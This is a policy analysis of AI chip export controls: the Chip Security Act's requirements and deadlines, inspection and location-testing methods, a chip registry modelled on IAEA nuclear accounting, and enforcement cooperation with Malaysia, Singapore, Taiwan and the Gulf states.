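A deadline for each chip's first location test would help catch chips that smugglers divert in transit. If an exported chip hadn't answered a test within, say, 90 days of shipment, the seller would have to find out why.

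### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would let the commerce secretary require location tests, but the secretary could choose other checks instead. A detailed version of its terms appears in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill. It lists these options:

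- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the secretary considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips
- location tests using a trusted landmark server
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination

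The secretary would have to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Japan might only have to send statements, while a little-known buyer in Malaysia might have to accept inspections and location tests.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed much the same options in July 2025, eight months before the Semiconductor Industry Association objected to "blanket mandates", so this flexibility was not a late concession to industry. The association could still fear that the secretary would choose the strictest option for everyone.

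The June text limits who can rely on a written statement. The secretary must be satisfied that the US company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. That would make it harder for a smuggler's shell company to comply just by signing a statement. However, the text does not define "United States-headquartered". A Chinese-owned company based in California, such as RiCloud AI, might argue that it qualifies for any chips it operates abroad.

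The requirements also would not apply to chips inside the United States. If a manufacturer put location software only on exported chips, a smuggler could buy chips sold in the United States and ship them abroad, as the defendants in Operation Gatekeeper allegedly did. Manufacturers could close this gap by putting the same software on every chip.

Supporters overstate one of the bill's safeguards. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy group, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in it directs the secretary to require them, which is weaker than a ban. It uses the same wording for location tests that need physical changes to the chip.

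### Deadlines and changes to the text

The main deadlines became longer after Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025. The table combines Rehman's comparison of the first two versions with the June amendment. Each period starts when the bill becomes law, unless otherwise noted.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
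| Rule on reporting failed checks to BIS | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but optional |
| Commerce studies stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Commerce requires any stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the study | Optional, up to 2 years after the study |

If the June terms became law in late December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report its plans to Congress by July 2027 and propose rules by September. Exported chips would need a mechanism by December 2027. Any stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030.

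The June amendment is also weaker than the March version. In March, the bill required checks on exported chips "to the maximum extent practicable", but in June it required them only as far as they matched the recommendations that the Commerce Department had sent to Congress. If the department recommended occasional audits, the law might require little more. The change to reporting could matter just as much, because a failed check is of little use if BIS isn't told about it.

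CSIS complained that an earlier draft didn't specify what would happen if someone broke a chip's security or faked its signals. The June text partly addresses this, since its optional reporting rule could cover tampering. It would also let the secretary waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice if, among other conditions, they put too great a burden on American companies whose foreign competitors aren't tracked.

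Shepardson and Freifeld report that the December defence bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but they do not give the deadlines or the permitted methods. It is therefore unclear whether the bill keeps the June terms, returns to the March ones or sets different ones.

### The bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to send the Chip Security Act to the full House, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. After that vote, The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a page that follows the bill, still listed it as waiting to pass both the House and the Senate. Some accounts wrongly say that Congress passed the bill that month.

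Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Jensen Huang testified before his committee the same day. The timing is consistent with the Nvidia scandal having helped the measures, but it doesn't show why Scott backed them.

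Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text when it came out on 8 December, so the tracking requirement was not yet law. Congress was on track to pass the text within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### Whether owners could prepare for inspections

Rehman's complaint about "periodic" inspections is fair, but the Commerce Department could fix the problem without a new law. The word doesn't require regular intervals, so the department could write rules allowing inspections at short notice or on random dates. The June text doesn't require this, and data-centre owners will probably ask for predictable visits.

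Surprise inspections would help most against an owner who borrows chips just for the inspection. They would help less against dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case, because those can stay in the racks all year. One defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them and confirm that the equipment works.

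An inspector could also use the chips' secret keys to detect dummies. The inspector would pick a server, have it switched on and have its chips sign a random number. A dummy with a convincing sticker would fail because it lacks a valid key. This test would work even at a site with no internet connection, because the inspector would be next to the machine.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that officials pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them in for inspection. An owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would leave little time to bring it back from China. Occasional requests should be manageable because data centres already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a fake, and officials would need a reliable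 list of chips to choose from. The June text would allow the secretary to keep such a list but wouldn't require it.

### Whether a year is too long

Rehman wants the Commerce Department to move much faster than the law would require, partly because he fears AI could become dangerous before the deadlines arrive. Whether or not that fear is justified, waiting would give smugglers more time to operate without the new checks. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, another 480,000 H100-equivalents would enter China during the first year. Starting the checks sooner could stop some of them, though not all.

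A year seems reasonable for location tests and may even be optimistic. The original 180-day limit would have given manufacturers little time to find faults in software that smugglers would be trying to defeat. Inspections and company statements don't need new technology, so the department could introduce them sooner, starting with the riskiest buyers. But it would still need inspectors, and BIS may not have the money to hire many by then.

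The later deadlines are harder to defend. The June text still limits the first requirements to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. If Nvidia's delay test wasn't ready in December 2026 but worked well by the following summer, companies could argue that it had to wait for the second round of rules. That round is optional and could take until 2030, when many of the chips exported in 2027 would be nearing the end of their useful lives.

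## Counting chips the way nuclear material is counted

A location test can show roughly where a chip is, but officials also need a list of the chips that should be there. Nuclear inspectors have used similar records for decades. In a method called material accountancy, they compare recorded stocks and transfers with a physical count to find what is missing.

### How the nuclear balance works

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its safeguards glossary explains how the operator of a site closes its books. The operator takes the last physical count, adds what has arrived, subtracts what has left and compares the result with a new count:

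opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

"Shipments" here covers every recorded decrease, including waste. Suppose a store holds 100 fuel assemblies, receives 20 and ships 30. It should have 90 left, so if inspectors count 89, one is unaccounted for. For items that can be counted individually, the IAEA expects the records and the count to match and investigates any difference, although the cause may be a bookkeeping mistake.

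Nuclear material in powder or liquid form is harder to account for because the operator has to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If 800 kg passed through such a plant between counts, the uncertainty would be about 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as enough plutonium for a bomb. Statistical tests typically raise an alarm only when the gap between the recorded and measured amounts is two or three times the uncertainty, so a government could remove a bomb's worth without triggering one. Chips don't have this problem because inspectors can count them one by one.

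Seals reduce the need for recounting. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last count, and some seals have electronics that log each opening. Inspectors also check the container itself, since someone could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, so inspectors check the contents to see whether anything is missing.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts, because if they count after that, they may discover a loss too late. The IAEA estimates that this conversion takes seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

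An operator could also borrow material from another site on inspection day. To prevent this, the IAEA can inspect linked sites at the same time or arrive on random dates at short notice. At some fuel factories, operators regularly send their records to a secure electronic mailbox before they know whether inspectors are coming, so they can't change them after learning of a visit.

### What the accounts missed in Iraq

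Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Thorne (1992), who led one of the postwar inspection teams. The accounts of declared material proved largely right. The first postwar team quickly located most of the material, although Iraq had moved some used fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland.

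Under pressure from the UN Security Council, Iraq then admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some while making phosphate fertiliser. It had also worked secretly on several ways of enriching uranium. Iraq had removed the equipment from one site, Tarmiya, before inspectors arrived, but they noticed that the site's electricity supply was far too large for the transformer factory Iraq said it was.

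Baute, who then ran the IAEA's Iraq office, acknowledges in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the secret programme had gone undetected for a decade. He blames a general assumption that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep their promises, which left the IAEA checking only what they declared. He had reason to spread the blame beyond his own agency, but Thorne's account supports him. Inspectors could correctly count everything in the declared quarter of Tuwaitha without learning anything about the rest.

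Iraq also denied that it had broken the reporting rules. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, Iraq argued that it had enriched far less than the 75 kg at which it had to notify the IAEA, and had tested only one centrifuge. The IAEA disagreed. A chip registry that exempted small holdings would invite similar arguments, and a smuggler could divide a large order among many small companies.

Even the declared material was less safe than it appeared in the accounts. According to Baute, Iraq tried to recover highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel. With two inspections a year, Iraq could have had nearly six months between visits, and the IAEA now estimates that converting such fuel into bomb parts takes one to three months. Even an accurate count at the next inspection could have come too late to prevent the conversion.

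### Equipment that was never in the accounts

The network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed a different gap. It sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Much of what it sold was centrifuge designs and parts, which contain no uranium or plutonium, so nuclear material accounts didn't include them. Workshops in several countries made the parts, and middlemen shipped many of them through Dubai. In October 2003, US and British intelligence agencies identified a ship taking centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya, and the authorities had it diverted to Italy.

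Chip smuggling resembles Khan's trade more than Iraq's hidden uranium. In both trades, brokers buy manufactured goods, often from companies that don't know the real customer, and ship the goods through other countries. To expose Khan, investigators needed information about who was making and buying the equipment, which more careful counting of uranium wouldn't have provided.

### How the Additional Protocol widened access

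In 1993 the IAEA began working out how to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. This work led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, an agreement countries can add to their ordinary safeguards. A country that adopts it must report more of its nuclear research and manufacturing, describe every building on its nuclear sites, and declare exports of specified equipment every three months.

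Inspectors can also ask to see any part of a nuclear site, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection, and can request access elsewhere to settle a question about the country's declaration. They can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and test the cloths for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal past work even after the equipment has gone.

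Baute argues that with these powers, inspectors would have prevented most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible because inspectors were already visiting the site. They would have been less likely to find Tarmiya because they first needed a reason to go there. Export declarations might have revealed some of Khan's trade, but a government can report only the exports it knows about, and the protocol applies only in countries that have adopted it.

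### Designing the same account for chips

A chip registry could keep the same kind of balance for each data centre, warehouse or reseller. It would need to record five things.

**Identity.** The manufacturer would register each chip before selling it. The registry should link the chip's serial number to something inside the chip, such as its secret key, because smugglers can move printed labels between machines, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did. The registry would also record which server holds the chip, and technicians would update the entry after a repair.

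**Transfers.** The seller and the buyer would each report every sale. The IAEA already matches such reports for nuclear shipments. If a reseller reports sending 800 chips and the buyer reports receiving 792, officials know that eight chips, a server's worth, are missing and which serial numbers to look for. The chips could stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirms receipt. That would give resellers a reason, which many now lack, to find out who their customers are.

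**Location.** Each site would have its own account, so a company would have to record moving servers even between two of its own sites. US officials have already asked for something similar. Fortune (2025) reported in March that they wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers wouldn't "suddenly move to another ship". A country's small owners could share one account, as the IAEA allows for small holders of nuclear material.

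Owners would file up-to-date lists of their chips before they knew whether an inspector was coming. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the listed chips. Tom's Hardware mentions cases of people removing AI chips from servers after an inspection, so inspectors would sometimes have to return soon afterwards. Seals would help with chips in storage. If Nvidia had sealed its crates at the factory, its staff might have been able to account for some of the boxes that Megaspeed wouldn't open. Seals would be less practical in a working data centre, where technicians have to open servers for repairs.

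**Destruction.** The IAEA warns that operators can hide a diversion by recording false waste or losses. A chip owner could likewise sell chips to a smuggler and write them off as broken. Iraq secretly destroyed equipment and documents in 1991, which Baute calls its most damaging act of concealment, and inspectors later had to dig in the desert to count what was left. To avoid a similar problem, chip owners could keep dead chips until an inspector or approved recycler has recorded them. If about 0.45% of chips fail each year, as in the small group mentioned earlier, an owner of 100,000 would expect to lose roughly 450 a year, so a report of 5,000 dead chips would justify a visit.

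### Megaspeed's balance

A Bloomberg investigation, quoted by Epoch AI, gives figures for Megaspeed that are detailed enough to try the method. The opening stock is zero because the company was founded in 2023.

| Entry | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock in 2023 | 0 |
| Plus reported imports to November 2025 | 136,000 |
| Minus recorded shipments to others | No figure in the quoted reporting |
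| Minus stock that Nvidia counted | 86,000 |
| Left to explain | 50,000 |

The missing chips make up 37% of the imports, and Epoch AI estimates that they are worth about $1.7 billion. A nuclear inspector would investigate a gap that large, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Megaspeed may have returned some of the chips, lawfully resold them, stored them in boxes, or kept them at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Some may have arrived after Nvidia's count.

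The gap between the two totals could be larger, because Bloomberg described the 136,000 as a minimum. The totals may also measure slightly different things. Bloomberg said Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to" some 86,000 chips, which suggests that someone converted a count of machines into a number of chips. A registry that lists each chip would avoid this conversion.

Inspectors would then test each explanation. Suppose Megaspeed produced papers for 20,000 lawful resales and inspectors found 15,000 chips in boxes. That would leave 15,000 missing. The companies that supposedly bought the 20,000 should list the same serial numbers in their own accounts. If they didn't, those chips would go back on the missing list.

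According to Tom's Hardware, US officials spotted the problem with a cruder balance, when they noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. Anyone who has import records and knows a site's power supply can make this kind of check. If a data centre had 20 megawatts for computing and each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the site could run about 13,000 chips. If the owner had imported 40,000 chips for the site, it would have to account for the other 27,000 or so.

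### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula starts from the chance that the inspector finds no missing chips. If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

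| Share of chips missing | Checks for a 50% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

The IAEA uses a slightly different formula that accounts for the size of the stock. When 1% is missing, it gives 296 checks for a stock of 10,000 chips and 300 for a million, so a huge data centre needs barely more checks than a medium-sized one. At Megaspeed, 37% of the imports were unaccounted for, so seven random checks against the import records would have had about a 96% chance of finding a gap.

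The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The inspector chooses from a complete list of chips that should be there.** An inspector who picks chips from the racks will find every one of them, because the missing chips aren't in the racks.
- **Every listed chip has the same chance of selection.** Suppose a company has 100 equal-sized sites and all the missing chips, 1% of the total, come from one of them. An inspector who checks 100 chips at each of three random sites has made 300 checks, but has only a 3% chance of visiting the right site.
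- **The inspector recognises a fake.** If dummies fool the inspector half the time, the 95% chance falls to about 78%.
- **The owner can't move chips during the inspection.** Otherwise the owner could bring in whichever ones the inspector asked for.

Drawing a random sample from a company's full list of chips could mean travelling to dozens of sites to see a few chips at each. It would be cheaper to pick a random group of sites and check a sample of chips at each, but the inspector would need a different calculation to allow for chips that go missing in batches.

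Errors in the registry would also cause false alarms. If clerks had recorded the wrong location for 0.5% of chips and none had been smuggled, inspectors who checked 300 chips would still find at least one apparently missing 78% of the time. Officials would need time to sort mistakes from diversion before accusing anyone. They could compare an owner's error rate with those of similar companies, or look for signs that the missing chips were the newest and most valuable ones.

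### How the proposals differ

Several researchers have proposed parts of such a system, often with aims that go well beyond smuggling. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" among governments. It would start with a unique identity for each chip and a registry, then add random audits and records of who had held each chip. Features built into the chips would come later. Only countries that met international standards for regulating advanced AI could import the best chips.

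Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also want a worldwide registry and checks on buyers. They want governments to be able to halt the training of very powerful AI systems, so they would add limits on how much computing each chip can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies less on new technology. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras to check that none are removed.

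Grunewald and Fist's plan for notices to BIS, described earlier, is narrower and better suited to export controls. The notices would supply the receipts and shipments, but officials would still need physical counts to complete the balance. The 2026 proposals would add some of those counts. Avellar and Grunewald would have owners send in randomly chosen chips, and the June version of the Chip Security Act would allow periodic inventories at buyers' sites.

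| Proposal | Main aim | Record of transfers? | Physical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Keep advanced chips in countries that regulate AI | Yes | Random audits |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Allow a halt to large training runs | Yes | Audits of the supply chain |
| Grunewald and Fist | Catch smuggling | Yes | Mainly location software |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 | Catch smuggling | Optional | Inventories, if the secretary chooses them |

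A registry is a list of serial numbers and owners, so it wouldn't have to wait for meters that count a chip's calculations. Ansari cites estimates that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough. But Ansari also warns that controls built into chips are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. A registry has the same limitation and will miss more chips as other manufacturers grow.

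### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one important way. Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, whereas Iraq could get uranium from its own phosphate. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has between six and 59 manufacturers. A registry could therefore start at the factory, before any chips could go missing.

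This partly solves the problem of undeclared sites. If a smuggler fills a secret data centre with registered chips, those chips must be missing from somebody's account. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. But the gap wouldn't show where the chips were. To find them, investigators would need other evidence, such as a warehouse with an unusually large power supply. Ansari says infrared images can reveal the heat from undeclared data centres, but investigators can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, by power use alone.

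A registry would also have trouble with the chips already in use. It would have to start from a count of existing chips, and by January 2026 companies had sold the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Honest owners could register theirs, but smugglers wouldn't, and a missing entry wouldn't prove that a used chip had been smuggled, because the chip might be older than the registry. Nvidia's sales records would identify many of the first buyers. Unlike plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years, most of today's chips will be obsolete within several years, so the problem should shrink with time.

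Small thefts are hard to detect among millions of chips. The IAEA can plan around the 8 kg of plutonium needed for a bomb, but no similar number of chips separates a harmless loss from a dangerous one. One possible threshold comes from BIS's November rule on remote access and equals roughly 760 H100s. If 760 chips were missing from a worldwide list of 15 million, inspectors would need about 59,000 random checks for a 95% chance of detecting the loss. They would do better to keep a separate balance for each owner and inspect risky owners more often.

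Chips are also easier to move undetected than nuclear material. A radiation detector may pick up plutonium passing through a gate, and a cloth swipe may collect uranium particles long after the material has gone, but chips leave no such traces. Chips also need no further processing, so a diverted server can start work soon after it reaches China. Inspectors would rarely catch the diversion before then, although noticing early that chips are missing could still stop the next shipment.

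The comparison is weakest for remote use, because a person can benefit from a chip without moving it, and an inspector would still find every chip in its place. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

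A second account could cover how owners use their chips. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If its customer records account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are enough to run about 400 chips all month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar calculation for detecting secret training runs, and Ansari says cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing. But the companies would have to record usage honestly and identify the real customer.

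## Who should keep the records and carry out inspections

The information a chip registry can provide depends on who runs it. BIS can demand records from American sellers but has few inspectors abroad. Malaysian customs officers can open a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport but may not know who bought the servers inside. The table compares four ways of dividing the work, which governments could also combine.

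| Arrangement | Who reports | Who can check | What a discrepancy leads to | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger BIS | Each owner, when chips move or change hands | BIS officers, where the host country admits them | A US investigation, fines or a ban on further supply | US taxpayers, plus owners' paperwork |
| Legal duties on sellers and data centres | Sellers and operators | The companies first, then BIS | The company investigates or risks a penalty | The companies, and probably their customers |
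| Cooperation with transit countries | Importers and exporters, to local customs | Local customs and police | Seizure or prosecution under local law | Mostly the transit country |
| An international body | Governments | International inspectors | A report to member governments, which decide what to do | Member governments, or buyers through a fee on each chip |

### A notice to BIS for each transfer

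BIS has no routine record of chips that one foreign company sells to another. The notice Grunewald and Fist propose would create one. They drafted the regulation, modeling it on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras, and think BIS could adopt it without new powers or a bigger budget.

Under the draft, an owner must report when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location within three months and a foreign company or place is involved. The report includes each item's serial number, whether the owner has declared it lost, and the names of the new owner and whoever runs the new site. Moving servers between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location. Leasing doesn't count as a change of ownership, so an owner who rented out a server without moving it wouldn't have to report it.

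Grunewald and Fist describe a one-month deadline for reporting a transfer, but their draft gives owners until the end of the month after the transfer, so BIS might not hear of a sale on 1 March until 30 April.

Smugglers could also evade the 100-item limit. The draft applies to export code 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies containing advanced chips. If BIS counted an eight-chip server as one item, an owner could move 800 chips every three months without reporting them. A smuggler could then keep a 10,000-chip order below the limit by splitting it among 13 shell companies. Counting chips instead of servers would make this harder, as would adding together the holdings of companies with the same owner.

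Only the old owner has to report a transfer, so BIS would have no report from the new owner to check it against. A smuggler wouldn't report sending chips to China, but the smuggler's company would remain the last recorded owner, which would give investigators a place to start. Requiring each buyer to confirm receipt would expose a seller who had invented the buyer.

The claim that BIS needs no extra money is doubtful. Owners would email their reports as spreadsheets, and in 2024 the agency's case system didn't accept Excel files. Grunewald and Fist want BIS to build a database for the notices, but somebody would have to pay for it and follow up on the gaps it revealed.

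They also want US intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and warn BIS about shipments that are about to leave. The agencies now help BIS mainly with licence reviews. Better intelligence would help most with owners who file false reports or none at all.

### Rewards for informants

Companies that profit from a diverted server have little reason to report it, but a reward could motivate an accountant or a warehouse worker to do so. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would pay informants out of the penalties collected from export violators.

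Grunewald and Fist recommend paying informants 10% to 30% of the penalty, the same share that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial-markets regulator, pays. Foreigners would qualify, and informants with a lawyer could stay anonymous. To keep small cases from overwhelming BIS, they suggest paying nothing for violations worth less than $1 million.

For the reported $120 million order of Nvidia H100s, a penalty of twice the deal's value would be $240 million, so an informant could earn between $24 million and $72 million. But the buyer used a Malaysian shell company, which probably couldn't have paid the penalty. If awards depend on what BIS collects, informants will have more reason to report wealthy American companies than foreign smugglers. BIS could partly correct this by paying a fixed sum for any tip that lets officials recover chips.

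The SEC's record suggests that insiders respond to such rewards. The agency has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011. Each award is 10% to 30% of a penalty, so the penalties in those cases must have totalled between $7 billion and $22 billion. The SEC might have discovered some of the violations and collected some of that money without the programme.

Grunewald and Fist would also allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which private individuals sue export violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, already allows these lawsuits, and they brought in about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered under that law in fiscal 2022. Smuggling would be harder to prove in such a lawsuit than overcharging by a contractor, because the government has the contractor's invoices, while much of the evidence about a diverted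 chip is in other countries. Rewards for tips seem the better place to start, because BIS can check a tip before anyone goes to court.

### Penalties for ignoring warning signs

The Senate investigators who examined chips in Russian weapons recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into serious warning signs. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS is reportedly reluctant to penalise companies without proof that they knew of a violation.

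Such a penalty could backfire unless the law also said what companies must check. A company that asks fewer questions will see fewer warning signs, and could then claim it ignored none. A short list of required checks would remove that advantage. It might include confirming that the buyer's address exists and that the site has enough power for the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) partly does this. It requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts supplying computing power above the threshold to companies headquartered in China, its owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a holder that had no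 part in the original purchase. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several of them.

Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily fine a Malaysian company with no property in the United States, so its main threat is to cut off future chips. That should worry an operator that wants to expand, but it would matter much less to a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment.

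### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan do

Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025, but it doesn't require a licence to import them. Its data centres don't have to disclose their users, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Officials can therefore demand a permit for chips leaving the country without having a full list of the chips that came in.

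The permit rule has led to some seizures. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth about US$13 million that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026); the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October Malaysia intercepted another US$12.2 million of servers, falsely declared as electric components (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)).

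The two seizures together are worth less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. The seizures and the trade records cover different periods, and some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Even so, Malaysian customs is probably catching only a small part of the illicit trade.

#### Each government waited for the other

As early as March 2025, US officials reportedly asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment. Yet on 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

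The United States may not have a complete list either, because shipping a server from Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't routinely produce a US declaration. The November rule should help, since sellers now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. BIS will therefore learn the names of new buyers and could pass them on, but it will still have to ask Nvidia and the server makers about earlier buyers.

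Information about suspects also moved slowly between governments. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Two days later Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies, although US investigators had inspected Megaspeed's facilities with Singaporean officers that June. House Democrats have asked for records of how US officials handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

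After the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Malaysia quickly ordered the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven listed firms or do business with them. Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, reported that customs would help review whether companies had illegally re-exported chips. The government was also considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

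Malaysia has strong reasons to satisfy both the United States and China. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and the industry estimates that about half their capacity serves the Chinese market. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres stalled after the Megaspeed revelations. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has promised to enforce export laws but rejects conditions that would stop Chinese companies from investing.

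So far the United States has relied heavily on threats. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and that it may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Threats can persuade ministers to cooperate, but names and serial numbers would be more useful to a customs officer deciding which crate to open. The United States could share them with very little effort.

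#### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore arrested three men in early 2025 and charged them with fraud for allegedly lying about the final destination of $390 million of AI servers sent to Malaysia. Fraud law helps when a buyer deceives a supplier, but it would be harder to use if the supplier knew where the servers were going. Singapore's government has also said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' own export controls.

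Taiwan assembles many of the servers, so its customs service could record them before the first resale. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to ship controlled goods to. The list won't stop a shipment addressed to a new shell company in Singapore. It is unclear how often Taiwan has enforced the permit rule for AI servers.

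### The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

The United States has negotiated large sales of AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the White House announced an AI partnership with the Emirates and said the country had promised strong protections against the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

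The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its announcement didn't specify them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies report serial numbers or whether US officials may inspect a site without warning. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed security plan would help a thief. Publishing how often inspectors visit and what share of the chips they have accounted for would reveal much less.

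These agreements may be easier to enforce than rules for small resellers. G42 and Humain are well known and will probably want more chips, so the United States can withhold the next batch if the companies can't account for the last one. But this works only if American officials are willing to delay a politically important sale. The November rule on remote access also applies to data centres in the Gulf, and could require a separate licence if those data centres supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

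### How China tracks rare-earth magnets

China already tracks rare earths in some of the ways that others propose for chips. These metals are used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China produces most of the world's supply. Regulations in force since October 2024 require rare-earth companies to record in a government traceability system where their products go. In June 2025 Reuters reported that magnet makers also had to submit their trading volumes and customers' names online.

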